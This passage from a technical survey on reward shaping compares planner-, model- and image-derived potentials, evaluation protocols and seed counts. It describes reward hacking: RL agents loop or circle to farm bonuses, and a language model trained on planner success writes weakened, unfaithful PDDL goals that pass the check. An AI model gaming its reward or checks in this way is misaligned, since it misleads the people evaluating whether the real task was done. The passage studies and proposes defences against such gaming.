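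The second case was a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, it learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. Murphy describes this as switching between touching and not touching the ball, the same loop as opening and closing the door.

Andre and Teller, in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, describe two safeguards in the scoring system for a simulated soccer team they entered in a 1998 competition. A kick improved a player's score only if the player then saw the ball roll out of kicking range. They also limited how much each kind of success could contribute over a whole game. Approaching the ball could change the score by at most 0.001 points and kicking it by at most 0.01. Each goal counted for one point, up to ten, and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw, so the smaller items had almost no effect once a team could score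 goals.

Andre and Teller used evolutionary search instead of reinforcement learning, but limiting the total bonus is useful for both. Even a bonus of 0.01 each time the agent opens the door adds up to 0.5 after 50 openings, and nothing limits how often the agent can open it.

### Rewards written by a language model

Designers now often ask language models to write reward functions, and the same mistake has reappeared. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested such rewards in nine grid worlds and four simulated movement tasks. In one grid world, DoorKey-8×8, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

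Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each reward function as a short Python program, which didn't have to be based on a potential. In one version of the experiment, it had one attempt. In another, it could revise the function up to three times, after short training runs that produced success rates, average rewards and warnings about likely faults. The researchers then trained an agent with PPO for 3,000 episodes and measured success over the last 100. The table shows averages over ten seeds for four of the grid worlds.

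| Grid world | No shaping | Single attempt | With revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In DoorKey-8×8, one generated reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of episodes. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 0.02 on every step would total 2 over an endless walk, twice the maximum reward for reaching the goal.

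Wang and colleagues found two common faults in the generated rewards. Some were of this kind, accumulating with every step, and others were based on a misunderstanding of the environment, such as the wrong number for an action. They did not count how many failures came from each fault, so the success rates show how often the generated rewards failed to teach the task, but not how often agents gamed them. In LavaGap and FourRooms, the generated rewards did worse than no shaping.

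The researchers also tried to detect gaming automatically. Their program raised a warning when the average shaped reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The warning caught the circling agent, but there were also false alarms. An agent that has learned to fetch the key but not yet to open the door can also have a high reward and a low success rate.

The researchers repeated the experiment without this warning, using three seeds. Success rose from 71% to 100% in KeyCorridor and from 93% to 95% in DoorKey-8×8. They kept the warning partly to safeguard a third task, UnlockPickup, but success there was also slightly higher without it, at 25% compared with 21%. These differences are uncertain with so few seeds. The comparison with a successful episode would avoid some of the false alarms, because it tests whether finishing would have earned more.

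The warning failed in the running and hopping tasks. These tasks don't define success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and issued the warning in every round. The language model responded by removing useful parts of the reward.

Clearer instructions solved some of the problems before training began. In a separate test, the language models received a full description of the environment's interface and a list of common mistakes before their first attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro's first rewards led to 99.5% success in DoorKey-8×8 and 62.7% in KeyCorridor, while Claude Opus 5's led to 91.1% and 84.2%. Revision raised the averages in five of the six combinations of model and task, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

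### A planner's approval as the reward

The circling agent gamed a handwritten bonus, not one derived from a planner. Evidence about planner-derived rewards is mostly indirect. The closest measurement is in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026), which trained a language model to translate task descriptions into PDDL. The language model writes the symbolic model itself and is rewarded according to whether a planner can solve what it has written, whereas a shaped agent is rewarded for progress through a symbolic model.

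The language model can game this reward by writing an easier task. To test for this, the researchers compared the files with reference versions of the tasks. They call a file faithful if the planner can solve it and it matches the original task. The table shows averages over four planning domains, with Qwen2.5-7B as the underlying language model throughout.

| Version | Solved | Solved and faithful | Unfaithful share of solved files |
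|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, no training | 34.8% | 27.1% | 22.1% |
| Trained on the planner's success | 39.8% | 25.6% | 35.7% |
| Full method without the Judge | 44.1% | 29.4% | 33.3% |
| Full method | 70.8% | 66.3% | 6.4% |

Training on the planner's success increased the number of solved files but slightly reduced the number of faithful ones. The most common fault in the unfaithful files was a weakened goal (38.4%). The others had altered action definitions, altered object types or missing constraints.

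Gaming can explain only part of the 35.7%, because more than a fifth of the solved files were already unfaithful when the language model had no training and therefore no reward to game. The increase of about 14 percentage points is a better estimate of the reward's effect, although the two versions may have had different numbers of planner calls.

In the full method, the language model also learns to repair failed files, and a part called the Judge learns to predict whether the planner will succeed. The Judge's score is part of the reward for the first draft. Zhang and colleagues found that the Judge usually scored faithful files higher than unfaithful ones that the planner had also solved. This is somewhat surprising, since the Judge learned only from the planner's results, without labels for which files were faithful.

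How much the Judge contributes is unclear. Without it, the method still produced faithful files for 13% of tasks in a blocks domain with disguised names in one comparison, but solved none of the tasks in that domain in another. The full method's low rate of unfaithful files is encouraging, though a check that doesn't depend on the planner's success would protect better.

### Are symbolic rewards easier to inspect?

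People can read a symbolic reward, whereas a learned reward may be a network with millions of parameters. This makes some kinds of gaming easier to catch before training. A program can treat the symbolic model as a small environment, add the proposed bonuses and compute the best policy by value iteration. With the closable door, the key-and-door model still has only seven reachable states, and the calculation finds the loop at the door. A network that computes rewards from camera images has no comparably small set of states to check.

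The calculation covers only what the model contains, so it can't reveal the second key, the camera position that fools the classifier or the damage from ramming the door. It can't reveal a weak goal either, although a person who knows what the robot is for might notice that has-key is missing.

A readable reward can also contain a mistake that nobody notices. The reward of 0.02 per step was an ordinary line of Python. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, giving the language model a list of common mistakes helped it revise its rewards in KeyCorridor. Agents there reached 11.5% success when the model had only the numerical results, and 70.7% when it also had the list. In DoorKey-8×8 the figures were 68.6% and 87.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

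Here a language model was revising its own code, so the result is only indirect evidence about human reviewers. The PDDL files in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were readable too, and the planner accepted the unfaithful ones because it had no access to the original description. For a robot, the corresponding check is to watch some episodes after training and use a sensor that had no part in the reward to record whether the robot is in C with the right key.

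## Measuring whether shaping saved samples

To find out whether shaping saved environment steps, a designer has to train agents with and without it and compare them on the original reward. Details such as the starting values of a Q-table or the number of runs can determine the result.

### A test protocol

1. Fix the comparisons before training: which rewards, which tasks and which measure. If a researcher makes nine independent comparisons between methods that don't differ, with a 5% risk of a false positive in each, at least one will look significant 37% of the time.
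2. Tune every method equally. A designer who tries ten settings for the shaped agent should also try ten for the unshaped one.
3. Train at least ten agents with each method, each with its own random seed. The seed determines the initial network weights and the random actions.
4. Test the agents at regular intervals on maps or starting positions set aside for this purpose, and count only the original reward.
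5. Report the area under the learning curve, the final success rate and the number of runs that never learned.

The area under the curve is the success rate averaged over all of training. If two agents train for 3 million steps and their success rates jump from 0 to 100%, one after 500,000 steps and the other after 2 million, both finish at 100%, but their areas are 0.83 and 0.33. The mean area over several runs can also mislead, because a mean of 0.65 can come from ten mediocre runs or from seven good runs and three complete failures. Counting the failed runs distinguishes these cases.

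Ten seeds are enough only for large differences. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods whose results vary between seeds with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, each method needs about

n = 7.85 (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ²

seeds. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on fine-tuning models with reinforcement learning, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05. A gain of 5 percentage points then needs 16 seeds per method, and a gain of 2 points needs 99.

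The formula assumes that results follow a bell curve, but they don't when the agent learns in some runs and not in others. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, warn that departures from a bell curve make the estimated error rates inaccurate. Their later paper, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), compares how well different statistical tests handle them.

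Ranking several algorithms reliably is even harder. It can take hundreds to thousands of seeds per algorithm and environment, according to *Position* (2024). Instead of ranking, the paper recommends experiments that test a specific explanation of an algorithm's behaviour. For shaping, an experiment might test whether a potential helps because it leads the agent through a doorway.

### Costs that the step count leaves out

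A plot of success against environment steps leaves out the work of writing the symbolic model, building the labelling function and computing plans or heuristics. In *Using Uniform State Abstractions For Reward Shaping With Reinforcement Learning*, Burden and Kudenko (2018) say the main drawback of shaping with expert knowledge is the effort of encoding it.

Whether the design work is worthwhile depends on how long each step takes. Suppose a designer spends eight hours on the model and the labels, and shaping then saves 200,000 steps. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps per second would have needed only 200 seconds for those steps, so the designer has lost nearly eight hours. A robot that makes one movement per second would have needed almost 56 hours. The work is also more worthwhile if the same model can be used for several goals.

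Researchers sometimes forget to count the environment steps used for tuning. If the designer trains agents with five potentials and keeps the best, the total should include the steps from all five. A fair report gives these steps, the hours of human work and the computing time alongside the learning curve.

### Crossing a strip of lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar followed much of this protocol in November 2026. They registered the conditions, measures and statistical tests of their main experiments in advance. Their PPO agents had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from one corner to the opposite corner. In the easier task, a wall with a single opening blocked the way. In the harder task, the barrier was a line of lava, and stepping into it ended the episode with a reward of 0. The map changed in every episode. Reaching the goal earned a reward between 0.1 and 1, depending on speed, and episodes stopped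 after 324 steps. The agents had no memory and saw only 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells.

The researchers compared two potentials, both equal to minus the distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start. One used the straight-line distance, which ignores walls and lava, and the other used the shortest path around them. They also tested a naive bonus that rewarded every decrease in straight-line distance but didn't penalize increases. All agents had the same settings except for the reward. The researchers did 160 runs of 3 million steps each, with ten seeds per condition.

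The table shows most of the results. "Early deaths" are the share of training episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava.

| Task and view | Extra reward | Mean area | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, 7 by 7 | None | 0.56 | 76% | 1 of 10 | 22.5% |
| Lava, 7 by 7 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 61% | 3 of 10 | 53.3% |
| Lava, 7 by 7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 93% | 0 of 10 | 28.9% |
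| Lava, 7 by 7 | Naive bonus | 0.00 | 0% | 10 of 10 | 7.7% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | None | 0.44 | 71% | 2 of 10 | 18.7% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 71% | 1 of 10 | 58.2% |
| Lava, 5 by 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.79 | 89% | 0 of 10 | 43.0% |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | None | 0.94 | 96% | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | Straight-line potential | 0.82 | 93% | 0 of 10 | – |
| Wall, 5 by 5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.65 | 68% | 3 of 10 | – |

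On the lava task, the unshaped agents failed mainly because they couldn't find the opening. They often died early in training, but after about 100,000 steps most failures were timeouts, and in 88% of those timeouts the agent had not crossed the lava. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, so it helps agents find it.

Schubert and colleagues had found something similar when choosing a potential for their pushing robot. A potential based only on the box's distance from its target worked best in an easy example. It failed in a harder one, where the robot first had to move around the box, and a plan-based potential did better.

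To compare two rewards, Khabibullaev and Dandekar used a permutation test, which doesn't assume the data follow a bell curve. It pools the 20 areas, divides them into two groups of ten in all 184,756 possible ways, and counts how often the difference between the groups is at least as large as the observed one. They then corrected the results for the number of comparisons. The advantage of the shortest-path potential over no shaping was borderline with the wide view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the narrow one (p = 0.007).

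The straight-line potential did not differ significantly from no shaping on the lava task, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. With the wide view, the standard deviations between seeds were 0.32 and 0.35. Detecting a true difference of 0.12, about the size observed, would take roughly 120 seeds per method by the formula above.

The early deaths fit the earlier stairwell example, in which a negative potential rewards the agent for ending the episode anywhere. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earned about 0.5 under the straight-line potential, while the best ordinary step earned about 0.12. The straight-line potential also draws the agent towards the lava's edge, which probably explains why it caused more deaths than the shortest-path potential. The death rates were not among the registered comparisons, but the increases are large. On a physical robot, such failures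 would be harmful even if the final policy were better.

None of the 20 agents with the naive bonus learned either task. They walked in loops and collected more than 11 in bonuses in an episode that timed out, compared with at most 1 for reaching the goal. Because training reward included these bonuses, a plot of it would have made the agents look successful.

On the easier task with the wide view, every method except the naive bonus had a mean area of about 0.9, which left little room for improvement. With the narrow view, three of the ten shortest-path runs never learned, while the other seven ended with success rates of at least 94%. Because these runs differed so much, their average loss of 0.29 was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), whereas the smaller but consistent loss of 0.12 with the straight-line potential was (p = 0.002).

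In the three failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, because a negative potential gives a small reward for every step of waiting. Khabibullaev and Dandekar therefore raised the potential by 1, so that waiting was penalized, and trained ten more agents. Two of them still never learned, so the reward for waiting can't be the whole explanation. The cause remains unknown, but the value network may be unable to estimate the potential's contribution from such a small view.

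The study covers only two small tasks and one set of PPO settings, and it takes its distances from a complete, correct map instead of a planner. A planning model with one fact per cell would give the same distances, because in pure navigation the shortest relaxed plan is the shortest path. A model with one fact per room would give much coarser distances, and a faulty model could lead the agent away from the goal. The results therefore show how accurate distances can help, but not how much of that benefit would remain with a typical symbolic model.

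### A constant that decides the result

The constant that Müller and Kudenko add to a potential can determine whether an experiment finds any benefit. Their choice of constant follows from the first update of a Q-table in which every entry starts at Q₀. If an ordinary step has reward r and shaping reward F, the update raises the entry only when

r + F > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Adding

c = r/(1 − γ) − Q₀

to every non-terminal potential removes r and Q₀ from this condition, so that the sign of the original F decides.

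They tested this in a 25-by-25 grid with γ = 0.95, a reward only at the goal, and a potential based on the exact distance to the goal. They set the table's initial values to −1, 0 or 1. For each initial value, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only when the constant added to the potential matched it. With the wrong constant, the agents did not improve at all. A researcher who set the initial values to 1 and left the potential unshifted would have wrongly concluded that shaping does not help, even with exact distances.

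The correction worked less reliably when every step had a reward of −1. With Q₀ = 0, the matching constant is −20. This constant rewards the agent for ending an episode anywhere, even at a time limit, and some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had stopped. In each run, the agent either learned very quickly or didn't learn at all, which an average over five runs doesn't show.

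With neural networks, the designer doesn't directly control the starting values, but the step reward still matters. In Mountain Car, where each step gives a reward of -1, the best results came from the constant that cancels this penalty. In Cart Pole, each step gives a reward of 1 and the episode ends when the pole falls. Potentials shifted upwards or left alone sped up learning. Those shifted downwards reward the agent for dropping the pole, and they led to scores near zero. These experiments used ten runs per setting.

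A fair comparison should report the initial values and the potential's constant. If researchers tune the constant for the shaped agent, they should also tune the initial values for the unshaped agent, because these values affect its exploration too.

### Potentials from a model that compares images

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (June 2026) derives its potentials from a model's comparisons of camera images. These potentials sped up learning in five robot-arm tasks and helped slightly in two more, with five runs per method. The researchers measured performance by the discounted original reward, so the shaping did not inflate the scores.

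However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the potential, because the agents' replay memories also differed in size. The unshaped agents stored up to 1,000,000 past steps, while the shaped agents stored 200,000. A smaller memory holds more recent experience, which could help or hurt learning.

A second experiment gives better evidence. The researchers replaced the image model with a program that knew the right answer and gave it with a fixed probability, then trained 20 agents at each level of accuracy on a door-opening task. Learning became faster once at least 60% of the answers were right. Since these agents differed only in the accuracy of the answers they received, the improvement must come from the guidance. Agents given only wrong answers started more slowly than the unshaped agents but ended up ahead of them. The researchers suggest that even misdirected shaping may improve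 exploration. The difference in memory size could also explain this result, and testing a shaped agent with the same memory and a constant potential would help separate the two explanations.

This method does not require writing a symbolic model, but it needs a lot of computation. The image models made 20 comparisons every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 in a run of a million steps. They had 8 or 16 billion parameters and ran on a single graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Ten comparisons per batch worked about as well as 20 or 40, so the computation could probably be halved.

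The image model was also biased toward the second image in a pair, which an accuracy figure alone would not reveal. In the four tasks on one of the two test suites, it preferred the second image at least 80% of the time, even though the researchers showed every pair in both orders. A designer can check for this bias before training by swapping the images.

### Advice on actions and a weak baseline

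Symbolic knowledge can also guide the choice of actions without changing the reward. Murari, Veronese and Meli (2026), in *Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization*, gave PPO logical rules such as "use the door if it is locked and you carry a key of the same colour". Their first method raises the probability of actions that match the rules. If five actions are equally likely and one matches the rules, its probability can rise from 1/5 to at most 1/3. The boost fades to zero during training, so a bad rule loses its influence. Their second method adds a term to PPO's training objective that pulls the policy towards the rules.

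The rules came from small tasks, and the researchers reused them unchanged in larger ones. In the hardest version of DoorKey, a 16-by-16 grid with four keys, only the first method came close to the best possible return. The second method had the highest final returns in two harder office tasks but did worse than plain PPO in a task with moving balls.

The reward-machine baseline had zero return throughout training in the four-key tasks, but this is weak evidence against reward machines in general. The baseline added bonuses and penalties for following the rules and for moving forwards or backwards in the machine, and the paper does not describe these as potential-based. The researchers also tuned the main PPO settings only on the smallest tasks and did not state the number of seeds. Elsewhere, a DQN agent did better in DoorKey with a reward machine written by a language model than without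 one.

Even potential-based shaping from a reward machine can do harm. *RECREG* (2026), which concerns safe exploration, tested an automatically computed potential in a grid world. One learner became slightly less stable and settled on a worse policy. Another learned the safest possible policy, which earned no reward.

### The studies side by side

The table compares the main learning experiments. "Runs" means runs per method and task, unless the entry gives another unit.

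| Study | Signal | Tasks | Runs | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grzes and Kudenko, 2008 | Plan steps | Maze of 13 by 18 cells with six flags | 10 | Gain: all six flags in some SARSA runs, at most one without shaping |
| Gehring and colleagues, 2021 | Relaxed-plan heuristics | Eight planning domains | 20 | Gain over no shaping in all eight |
| Schubert and colleagues, 2021 | Handmade plan | Simulated box pushing | 40 | Gain with a direct reward, no consistent success with a potential |
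| Guan and colleagues, 2022 | Landmarks | Four tasks with incomplete models | 10 | Gain with several skills per landmark, failure with a potential |
| Müller, Berg and Kudenko, 2023 | Plan steps with exponential growth | Four small grid worlds with faulty plans | 10 | Gain, largest on the longest task |
| Varricchione and colleagues, 2024 | Reward machine from all plans | Three crafting tasks, 41 by 41 cells | 10 maps | Better final policies than with one plan, but slower learning |
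| Müller and Kudenko, 2025 | Distance with an added constant | 25-by-25 grid and two control tasks | 5 or 10 | Gain or failure, depending on the constant |
| *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, 2026 | Comparisons of images | Seven simulated robot-arm tasks | 5 | Gain in five, slight gain in two |
| Murari and colleagues, 2026 | Rules that recommend actions | Grids up to 16 by 16, and moving balls | Not stated | Gain with the first method, mixed results with the second |
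| Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026 | Shortest-path distance | Two 9-by-9 grids | 10 | Gain on the lava task, three failed runs on the easier one |

Most of these tasks are small grid worlds, and none of the experiments used a physical robot, where saving steps would matter most. The studies often have enough runs to distinguish success from failure but too few to measure a moderate gain. They also use different learners, rewards and measures, so nobody can rank the signals by comparing rows.

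No published study seems to compare potentials from a plan, a relaxed-plan heuristic and landmarks using the same learner on the same tasks. Grzes and Kudenko came close. They compared plan steps with a count of flags, and every flag was a landmark of their maze, but they didn't count the other landmarks or test a relaxed-plan heuristic. Guan and colleagues compared a landmark potential with agents that followed a plan or landmarks through separate policies, so the signal and the way agents used it changed at the same time.

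A direct comparison of the three potentials could use key-and-door tasks of several sizes, with each potential scaled to stay below the goal reward. If the areas varied between seeds as much as they did for the unshaped agents on the lava task, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two potentials would take about 40 seeds per potential, and detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 160.
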